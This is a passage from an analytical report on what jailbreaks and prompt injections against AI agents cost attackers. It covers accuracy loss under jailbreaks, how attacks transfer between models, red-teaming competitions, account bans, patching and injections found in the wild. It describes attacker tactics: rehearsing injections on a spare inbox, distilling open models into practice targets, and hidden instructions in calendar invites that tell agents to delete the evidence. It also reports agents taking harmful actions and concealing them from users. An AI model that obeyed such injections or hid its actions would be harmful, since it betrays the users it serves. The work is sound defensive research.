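If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when it is jailbroken, the tax is 25%, the share of its original accuracy that it lost. To test this on questions with known answers, the researchers instructed a model to refuse ordinary questions, such as school mathematics problems, and then jailbroke it. A large tax would help defenders, because an attacker might pay for a jailbreak and get mostly wrong answers.

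Jailbreaks now cause only a small loss of accuracy when the most capable models answer questions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. One likely reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised questions.

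Stronger attacks did not do more damage to the answers either, contrary to hopes. Zhu and colleagues tested a universal jailbreak found by an automated search that adapted to the provider's filter, the sort of method FAR.AI excluded. On three Claude models, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. Software had therefore already found a reusable attack on well-defended models, although these models are older than the ones on which FAR.AI found nothing.

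If an attacker can recognise and discard wrong answers, the tax multiplies the price per useful answer by 1/(1 − tax). A tax of 7.7% adds about 8% to the price, and a tax of 33.1% adds about 50%. Both increases are small compared with the price differences between models. But an attacker without expert knowledge may not be able to tell which answers are wrong, and a single error can ruin a long procedure.

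The tax may also be higher for the work that agents do. Performance fell more on questions that demanded more reasoning, with an average loss of 21.8% on the hardest set and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training lost 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks. FAR.AI cites the study as showing that the tax disappears as models improve, but so far that holds only for answering questions. An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so a jailbreak that barely affects one answer could still make the agent fail the whole task.

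## Whether an attack that works once works elsewhere

An attacker who has paid for a working jailbreak or injection will want to use it on more than one target. The fourth premise holds that an attack that works on one copy of a model works on the others. But real targets are rarely all copies of one model in the same setting. The transfer rate, t, therefore depends on how the new target differs from the one the attacker practised on. The new target might be:

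- another copy of the same model in the same product
- the same model in a different product, or doing a different task
- a later version of the model
- another company's model

Each step down this list changes more of what made the attack work. Copies of a model have identical weights, so the same input produces the same probabilities for every next token. A different product built on the same model surrounds the attack with other text, such as its own instructions and the user's request, which changes the input. A later version also has different weights, though it probably shares much of its training with its predecessor. A rival's model may share only general training methods and some public data.

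### Two public competitions

Much of the evidence comes from two competitions run by Gray Swan, the firm behind the benchmarks discussed earlier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. They could attack as the user or through content that the agent read. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

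The second competition covered only prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so an attacker who doesn't care about concealment would succeed considerably more often.

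The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of those they submitted. They also had advantages that most injectors lack. They saw the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off their filters.

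### Another copy of the same model

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks once against every model, including the one each attack had originally worked on. Rerunning an attack on its original model is equivalent to sending the same text to another copy of that model in an identical situation. Many of these reruns failed, though the success rate was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models.

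An attack has the same chance of success on every copy of an agent, but the competition counted any attack that worked once. Suppose participants try 1,000 weak attacks that each have a 1% chance of working and ten strong attacks that each have a 90% chance. On average, ten weak attacks and nine strong ones succeed. When the organisers rerun these 19, about eight (43%) succeed again, and nearly all of those are strong attacks.

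An attacker can rehearse and keep only the texts that work reliably. For copies in the same setting, t is then close to the success rate in rehearsal, and the attacker knows that rate before contacting any victim. The premise holds in this form, and it gives the attacker an advantage over someone trying to deceive people.

### The same model in another product or task

Changing one setting can make an attack much more or less effective against the same model. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts when Claude Opus 5 reasoned before acting, and about 100 times when it didn't. In the coding tests with the stronger attacker, reasoning cut the attacks' success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 from 40% to 19%, but slightly raised it against Opus 5. An attacker who practised with one setting therefore can't safely assume that the results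 will hold with the other.

An attack can also face a different model when the task changes. On the Gray Swan benchmark, filters sent about half of Claude Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older Opus 4.8, but under 10% of its computer-use and tool-use runs.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested attacks across whole products. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker refined its attacks against one stand-in agent, and the researchers then used those attacks against several others. Injections succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's development kit. Claude Code, the most robust product tested, failed just over 25% of the time. The products ran on different models, so these figures reflect differences in both product and model.

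Agents were also more vulnerable when handling email, messages and calendars than when handling payments, shopping or travel bookings. Success against an email assistant is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on an agent that pays invoices. Agents followed hidden instructions more often when the attacker placed them in the description of a tool than in ordinary content such as an email.

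Some attacks work across many tasks. In the 2026 competition, the most widely successful family contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which between them succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) calls this a universal attack. The data don't establish that it works on all nine models in all 21 scenarios, because 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of model and scenario. The count also leaves out the template's failures. The other four families each succeeded in between three and eight scenarios.

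The 2025 competition's organisers tested one attack template, which needed only a new request filled in, across scenarios. It worked in 58% of them on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that most attacks were highly tailored to one scenario and one model.

### A later version

In browser tests, Anthropic reused attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 against later models. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 6.0% of attempts on Fable 5, 2.1% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5.

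The attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 (2.64%), but 20 of those successes came after the filter had been triggered and Opus 4.8 had taken over. Opus 4.8 handled only about 11% of the attempts, so the attacks worked on it roughly one time in six, compared with less than 1% of the time on Fable 5.1 itself. This fits the idea that attacks transfer less well between versions that are further apart, since Opus 4.8 is more closely related to Opus 4.7 than Fable 5.1 is. But the attempts that triggered the filter may also have been more effective to begin with.

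The rerun attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Participants had written 344 of the attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made that model look easier to attack. But even if all 344 had succeeded again, the other attacks would still have worked on it about 37% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore probably harder to attack, although participants may also have tried some of the other attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

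A new model version isn't always more resistant to attack. In Franco's jailbreak tests, simple rephrasing worked better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. An attacker can rerun old attacks with little effort after each release, and some will probably still work unless the developer has trained the new model against them.

### Another company's model

The reruns also show how well attacks on one company's model work on another's. The table gives results for several groups of attacks, sorted by the model on which they first succeeded.

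| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 50% or more (reruns) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150) | at least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (454) | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that worked on robust models transferred to other models far better than attacks that worked on weak ones. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 competition, where models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also had similar weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the pattern too, but it describes the same 2026 data, so it isn't separate confirmation.

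Attacks that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded no more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5, even though the two models belong to the same family. Family resemblance therefore can't fully explain how well attacks transfer between models.

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, while simple tricks are enough for weak models. This is plausible, but at least two other things could have raised the transfer rate of the Opus attacks. Participants could move between models, so some attacks on Opus may have been texts that had already worked elsewhere. Participants also beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those were probably easy scenarios for an attacker, where almost any model would have been more likely to fail. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 44 attacks.

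Dziemian also writes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything". That is too strong for a single text, since between 19% and 56% of the Opus attacks failed on each of the other models. An attacker with several such texts would have a better chance against any given model, unless the texts all fail on the same models.

Because of this asymmetry, an attacker has to choose between attacks that take fewer attempts to find and attacks that work on more models. Participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker whose targets all use weaker models therefore has little reason to develop an attack on Opus, but one who wants to reach Opus users has to practise on Opus itself, or at least on Sonnet.

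This also limits how much an attacker gains by rehearsing on a downloaded model. Anyone can download Qwen3 VL 235B, but none of the 276 attacks taken from it worked on Opus 4.5. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen because they had failed on every closed model it tested.

Attacks developed on downloaded models used to work better on other models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes early automated jailbreaks that were developed on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco. These jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for the Qwen attacks, which were injections. Still, an attacker can no longer count on a freely available model as a stand-in for the best-defended ones.

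### Why attacks carry over at all

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran the fullest test of an explanation for why jailbreaks transfer between models. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They made the prompts by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests. They collected ten replies to each prompt, and a judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how useful and harmful it was.

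A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score over the model's ten replies. The jailbreak counts as having worked on another model if at least one of that model's ten replies scores 0.5 or higher. This is a more lenient test than the single rerun in the competition.

The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. They fed both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the numbers each model computed for the last token of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each model, they then listed every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts whose numbers were closest to its own. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the two lists shared 50 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity would be 50/150, or one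 third.

Jailbreaks that were strong against one model were more likely to work on a second, and their strength predicted success better when the two models were similar. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among larger models (at least 14 billion parameters).

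A correlation like this could have some other cause, such as two developers using the same safety data. Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately made models more similar by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. In one of three experiments, they trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included some harmful requests with the Qwen model's own refusals, to preserve its safety training. Jailbreaks developed on the distilled Qwen model then worked better on the Llama model than jailbreaks developed on the original Qwen model.

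The imitator was not trained on the other model's answers to harmful requests, so an attacker could build a better practice target by asking only ordinary questions, which a provider would have little reason to block. However, the largest model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try the method on a leading commercial model. If imitation makes models share weaknesses, a company that trains its model on a rival's answers may also make it vulnerable to some of the same attacks.

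However, similarity can't explain why attacks in the competition worked well in one direction between Opus and Qwen and not at all in the other, because this measure is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, so their main result would not reveal such a difference. The target's own resistance must matter too. A shared weakness helps an attacker only if the attack is strong enough to exploit it in the better-defended model.

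Dziemian and colleagues suggest a broader cause for attacks that work across many model families. All these models are trained to follow instructions, and that training may leave them with similar flaws. The competition data fit this idea but can't test it, since every model in the competition had been trained this way.

### How the choice of attacks distorts the figures

The way a benchmark's attacks are selected affects the transfer rate it measures. Suppose participants write 1,000 attacks, of which 100 work on every model and 900 work only on the model they were written for. The true transfer rate is 10%. If the organisers keep only attacks that worked on at least two models, the benchmark consists of the 100 that work on every model, and the measured transfer rate is 100%.

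Both competition benchmarks used a milder version of this filter, because every attack in them had succeeded at least once. This still raised the success rate about fivefold on both the hardest and the easiest models to attack. The rate rose from 0.5% in the competition to 2.5% with the chosen attacks against Opus 4.5, and from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 2026 collection also has a bias in the other direction. The organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so the models that failed most often account for the most attacks. The collection includes 344 attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks on weak models transfer poorly to strong ones, so this mixture lowers the average transfer rate to robust targets.

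The newer Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's September report has a stronger upward bias, because it contains only attacks that had worked on several models. The success rates of 24% to 53% within 15 attempts for most rival models therefore overstate what a typical attack would achieve. This selection also makes Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07% per attempt good evidence that attacks that work on several models can fail almost completely on a new and robust one.

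Participants adapt their attacks to the models they are given, so those models also do worse on the resulting benchmark than equally robust models that nobody attacked. Opus 4.5's 2.5% attack success rate includes the 44 attacks that originally succeeded against it. At least half of these worked again, so attacks developed against other models succeeded at most 1.7% of the time. Anthropic's comparison leaves out the models that participants attacked, so it measures only attacks transferred from other models.

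### One email to a thousand inboxes

Scam scripts also transfer between people. In Ho and colleagues' hospital study, between 1.8% and 30.8% of recipients clicked, depending on the email's subject. These rates overlap with those for attacks carried from one company's model to another's, such as the 1% to 5% for attacks carried from GPT-5 and Grok 4 to Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because getting a click is much easier than getting a concealed harmful action, and the competition attacks had already succeeded before. The large advantage of attacking agents comes from copies of the same model, since different companies' models vary in what works on them, as people do.

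This is the main qualification to Anthropic's example of an email that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. In practice, some agents would escape for one of several reasons:

- A spam filter removes the email, or the user never asks for a summary.
- The agent runs on a different model, or on the same model with different settings.
- The product's instructions or safeguards stop the attack.
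- The agent has no tool that can do what the attacker wants.
- The attack works only some of the time, and this happens to be one of the failures.

These conditions can greatly reduce the number of agents an attack compromises. Suppose filters let half of the thousand emails through and 60% of the users who receive one ask for a summary. At most 300 agents then read the email. If 400 of the thousand users have the product on which the attacker practised, so do 120 of those 300, and an attack that works half the time compromises 60 of their agents. The other 180 users have different agents, on which the attack works 5% of the time. That adds nine, for a total of 69.

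The same 500 delivered emails would deceive about 21 people at the rate of dangerous actions that Lain and colleagues measured among employees. The agents are the easier target in this example, mainly because so many users have the same product. If only 100 of the thousand had it, the attack would compromise about 28 agents, not many more than the 21 people deceived.

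## What stops an attacker from trying again

In Gray Swan's tests, the attacker could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Real attackers may not get that many. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives two reasons: they usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and each new attempt makes detection more likely. If so, the first premise fits laboratory tests better than real attacks.

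Jailbreakers and injectors face these obstacles to different degrees. The provider can see every attempt a jailbreaker makes. Injectors may have no account to close, but they can't see how the agent responds to their attempts.

### What a jailbreaker loses by failing

Every attempt passes through the provider's computers unless the jailbreaker has downloaded the model. The provider can block the reply, limit the number of requests, close the account, or store the conversation for later study. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so it could research jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy does real harm to its relations with customers.

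A limit on requests mostly slows the attacker down. If each account can make 100 requests a day, a search that needs 1,000 takes ten days with one account or one day with ten.

Providers ban accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many accounts were banned for jailbreaking. The large number of bans also suggests that many of the accounts cost little to open.

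The more often a provider bans an attacker's accounts, the more a jailbreak costs. Suppose a provider closes an account after every 100 failed attempts, on average. A search with 1,000 failures then uses up ten accounts, which adds $200 if each costs $20 to replace. If the provider also demanded identification, the attacker might have to buy false documents. A scam worker quoted Gressel and colleagues $70 to $100 for a set, so ten sets would add another $700 to $1,000. FAR.AI modelled the price of a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro at $307 to $581, so bans could easily double or triple the price of a cheap jailbreak.

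An attacker would lose much more against a well-defended model. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes tests of Anthropic's defences in which 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though testers found narrower ones. If an outsider made as many attempts and was banned once per 100 failures, they would lose 1,980 accounts, worth about $40,000 at $20 each.

The rate of one ban per 100 failures is an assumption, because the ban totals don't show what share of failed jailbreaks lead to a ban. Monitoring also seems to have been weak at times. In a February 2026 report on risks including biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic said it had given less priority to offline monitoring, the checking of conversations afterwards with slower but more accurate filters, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. Anthropic later listed offline monitoring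 among its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5, so its priorities may have changed or may differ by type of risk.

Attackers might also replace accounts automatically. Anthropic tests whether its models can run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media that bans accounts and limits their activity. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. The normal versions refused to take part. The score covers the whole campaign, so it is only indirect evidence that a model can keep operating despite bans, and real platforms may be harder to fool than simulated ones.

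### What an injector loses by failing

An attacker can email an instruction to another person's agent without having an account with the agent's provider. But a failed injection leaves a copy of itself in an inbox or on a web page, where a scanner can find it.

*Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* (Robb, 2025) describes a product from the security company Proofpoint that checks emails for hidden instructions before delivering them. Proofpoint updates its detection models every couple of days, using the last few hundred million emails it has processed, so an attack that gets through on Monday may fail by Thursday. This account comes from Proofpoint, which sells the product, and doesn't include a detection rate.

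Scanners built for other purposes may not help much. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a PDF that criminals made to test a hidden instruction. The scanning service VirusTotal checked it with many antivirus programs, and none flagged it. Such programs mainly look for harmful code, and this file contained only an instruction in ordinary words. Proofpoint also doubts that an agent would act on text in that part of a file, so the attack may not work even though it evaded the scanners.

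An injector who gets no response can't tell whether to reword the text or give up, and every further email gives a scanner another chance to catch the attack. If each failure had a 1% chance of ending the attack, someone repeating the Gray Swan benchmark attacks on Fable 5.1 would have less than a 7% chance of succeeding before being caught. The later version of Shade, which succeeded in 57% of attempts on coding tasks, would have a 99% chance. Injectors therefore have good reason to practice somewhere other than on the real target.

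### Failing in private

An attacker who uses prompt injection can practice by opening an ordinary account, connecting the agent to a spare inbox and sending attacks there. The intended victim sees none of the failed attempts. The provider may see them, because the agent runs on its computers, but it will have trouble telling the attacker from a victim. In both cases the agent is reading hidden instructions that appear to come from someone other than the account holder, so if the provider closed every such account, real victims would lose theirs too.

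An account whose agent encounters a hundred versions of one attack in an evening would be a better warning sign, but even that may not stand out. Nasr and colleagues' automated search typically needed no more than about a hundred queries, which an attacker could divide among several accounts. A jailbreaker can also divide attempts this way but is easier to detect, because the attack is in the jailbreaker's own messages.

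An attacker can practise on a downloaded model without being watched, but attacks that work on a weak open model often fail on the best-defended commercial ones. Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that training the open model to imitate the target might narrow this gap.

For now, attackers targeting the best-defended agents must choose between practicing unobserved and practicing on a system that closely resembles the victim's. They can do both if the victim's agent runs on a downloadable model and they can guess the rest of its setup. They can then fail thousands of times unobserved before sending the real agent a single email.

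The objection is therefore stronger against jailbreakers of commercial models than against injectors, who can practice on the same product without the victim seeing their failed attempts. The evidence for this mostly concerns what attackers could do, and few published cases show how real injectors prepare.

### Who remembers an attack

A person who spots a fraud may remember it and warn colleagues. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, some reports of suspicious emails arrived within five minutes. An agent retains nothing from an attempt unless its software stores notes, but its developer can collect attempts from millions of conversations and change every copy the developer runs.

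Because agents are so alike that one attack can work on many of them, a developer can also protect them all with one repair. No employer has this advantage with its staff. Phishing training had only a small effect on the hospital employees Ho and colleagues studied, whereas a new filter applies to every request as soon as the developer switches it on.

But the developer has to find out about the attack first. A user can't report an injection if the agent followed it without telling them. The developer of a downloadable model doesn't see what happens on other people's computers and can't force them to install a fix. Even on its own service, a company can study past attacks only if it keeps customers' data, which some customers don't want.

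### How Anthropic patched Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such repair in unusual detail. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

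Over the next two weeks or so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Neither Anthropic nor *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives the number of attempts on which the 99% figure is based.

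If the technique had always worked before, blocking 99% of attempts would raise the average number of attempts per success from 1 to 100. At 20 cents an attempt, the average cost of a success would rise from 20 cents to $20. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But the published figure, like OpenAI's single scores, doesn't show whether the attempts are independent.

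The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the report. Attackers who revised that technique might do better, as Nasr and colleagues did against most of the defences they tested.

The jailbreak seems to have been of little use to an attacker, because all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon finding fell within this safety margin. The repair also affected ordinary users, because it made the classifier flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

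The case shows that a developer can change every copy of a model within weeks. It is a poor guide to how long a jailbreak normally works, because the government's order had cut off everyone's access to the model, including attackers', and had given Anthropic an unusually strong reason to hurry.

### What a patch does to the price of an attack

A patch doesn't refund what the attacker spent on development, but it limits how many successes share the expense. If an attack costs F to develop, succeeds r times a day and lasts T days, the fixed cost per success is

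F/(rT).

Suppose an attack has a fixed cost of $15,000 and succeeds ten times a day. If it works for 180 days, the fixed cost is $8.33 per success. If a patch ends it after a week, the fixed cost is $214 per success, and an attacker who wants to continue must develop another attack. If each new attack costs the same and also lasts a week, the attacker pays an average of $2,143 a day for access instead of $83.

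The next attack may cost less, because the attacker keeps the tools and skills from the first. It may also cost more if the defender has fixed weaknesses since then. In the February report, Anthropic observed that many of the universal jailbreaks found by testers exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also close others that nobody has reported.

How long an attack keeps working depends partly on whether it is public. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak for its biological and chemical safeguards would be publicly available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. By February 2026, it knew of none that had been public in the previous six months or more. But jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers had reported privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. It didn't publish the repair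 times.

An attacker can try to make a jailbreak last by keeping it secret, but then has fewer chances to profit from it. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak in this area, and over 100 people a month take part in the programme. Anyone who buys a jailbreak on the black market could report it to Anthropic for the bounty. A seller therefore has to find a few buyers who will stay silent, which leaves fewer uses over which to spread the cost F.

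Patching works best against someone who needs access for a long time, because someone who wants only one answer can get it before the patch arrives. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that lasts a few days would be of limited use.

Mass injections may also take effect before anyone can remove the messages. In the Storm pharmacy campaign, people were still clicking weeks after the emails arrived, which left time to remove them. Robb describes agents that can act on an email the moment it arrives. A calendar invitation can enter a victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, and Proofpoint found a criminal tool that exploits this. The hidden text in the tool's invitations also includes an instruction to delete the evidence, so there may be nothing left for a person to report.

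Developers also have to decide which jailbreaks deserve an urgent repair. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a disagreement over whether a separate claim, made soon after the release, was a real jailbreak at all. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools
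- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily others can obtain it

The ease-of-use scale counts retries as effort for the attacker, so a technique that needs many retries and skilled prompting scores lower than one that works on the first or second try.

### What attackers have done so far

To find out whether criminals were using injections, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for phrases common in injections. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each passage, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless pages, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

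Many of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts to improve AI summaries or promote a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to trap them on a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files on a user's computer. Google judged these attacks unsophisticated. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, who hadn't adopted the stronger methods security researchers had already published.

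Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be as small as from 25 pages to 33, or much larger. Google's scan also missed most social media and any injection that didn't use a familiar phrase. It couldn't cover private email, which an attacker would use to reach a particular company. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found a mixture of harmless and malicious injections.

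Later reports suggest that attackers have become more interested in making money. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A bank can't reverse these payments, so this kind of attack could work without money mules.

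Criminals are also selling software that puts injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint found subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. A tool that worked would let a buyer rent an attack instead of paying to develop one. But the advertisements don't establish that the tools work, and attacks made with the same software may be similar enough for a scanner to recognise them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that criminal forums have carried more offers to hire AI specialists, including prompt writers, since January 2026.

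Attackers can also plant harmful tools for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET found thousands of malicious items and tens of thousands of suspicious ones in the first half of 2026. These figures measure how many items were on offer, not how many victims they had.

The largest losses in these reports come from a case in which a criminal used AI agents as tools. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents in more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organisations. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran on Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models and that each scan of a target cost about $25. If each attack needed one scan, 100 attacks cost about $2,500, or about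 $93 per compromised organisation. This excludes the operator's time and the work of turning card records into money.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers other criminal uses of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Strong safeguards may have sent attackers to easier models, but Fable 5 was also public for only about nine weeks of those nine months, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

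### Why harm may lag behind laboratory results

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported that prompt injection still had only a handful of confirmed victims in May 2026. That seems surprisingly low compared with tests in which attackers succeed more than half the time.

Part of the explanation is that criminals already make money by deceiving people. Proofpoint suspects that they have too little reason to change their methods while these remain so effective. A criminal who can break into a company's systems for about $93 with AI help has even less reason to learn how to deceive the company's AI agents. A test can show that an attack is possible without showing that it is more profitable than the alternatives.

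Until recently, attackers also had less to gain from hijacking an agent. Google points out that AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably even when an attacker had taken control of them. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and as criminals use AI to cut costs. If Google is right, thefts could rise sharply even if injections get no better at fooling agents, because each success would be worth more.

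The laboratory rates may also overstate the danger, for the reasons Anthropic gives. Most real attackers haven't trained a model to attack the exact scenario, and Google found that few had copied even the published methods. This protection depends on attackers making little effort, and a $150 subscription could weaken it.

Some of the gap may come from harm that nobody has noticed. If a company's agent forwarded its files without reporting it, the company might discover the leak months later or blame it on a stolen password.

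## Whether using different models raises the attacker's cost

The first half of the fifth premise is that using different models doesn't restore the attacker's cost. Whether that is true depends on how the defender arranges the models.

- If different users rely on different models, a single attack can't spread as far.
- If several models must all approve an action, an attack has to get past every one of them.
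- If the attacker is free to choose among models, the easiest one sets the price.

The same extra model can therefore hinder an attacker in one setting and help in another.

### The argument about Microsoft

Security experts had a similar debate about operating systems. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because the same worm or virus could attack so many computers. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), they said more Apple and Linux computers would improve security, much as new strains of cotton had helped against the boll weevil. They also wanted governments to intervene, according to the digital rights group EDRi. Geer's employer, a security company, fired him, saying he hadn't got its approval to release the report.

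In *Monoculture on the Potomac*, Udell (2003) agreed that the monoculture was a global risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory". A security magazine then printed a debate between Geer and Dave Aucsmith on whether software monocultures exist and what they would mean. Geer's half, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), argued that monocultures need ever-increasing inputs to keep them going. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer claimed "total vindication" after Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code differently on different machines. However, Geer had wanted people to use different products, and Microsoft was only varying copies of one.

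*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the argument to cases where models from a single family write, defend and test the same software. An attack that fools one of these models may fool the others too, so the process has no independent check. The comparison with crops explains why sameness is dangerous, but it doesn't show how different two language models are.

### Different users on different models

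In the earlier example of one attack sent to 10,000 targets, a success costs $0.80 or $30.20, depending on whether the attack cost $300 or $15,000 to develop. If the targets are divided equally among four model families and no attack works on more than one, each attack can reach only 2,500 targets. At the same 5% success rate, it succeeds 125 times, and the cost per success rises to $2.60 or $120.20.

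If attacks carry over completely from one model family to another, using four families gives no protection. The table also includes two cases in which attacks carry over only partly, and the attacker develops one attack and sends it to everyone.

| How well the attack works on the other three families | Cost per success if F = $300 | Cost per success if F = $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $2.60 | $120.20 |
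| A tenth as well | $2.46 | $92.92 |
| Half as well | $1.28 | $48.32 |
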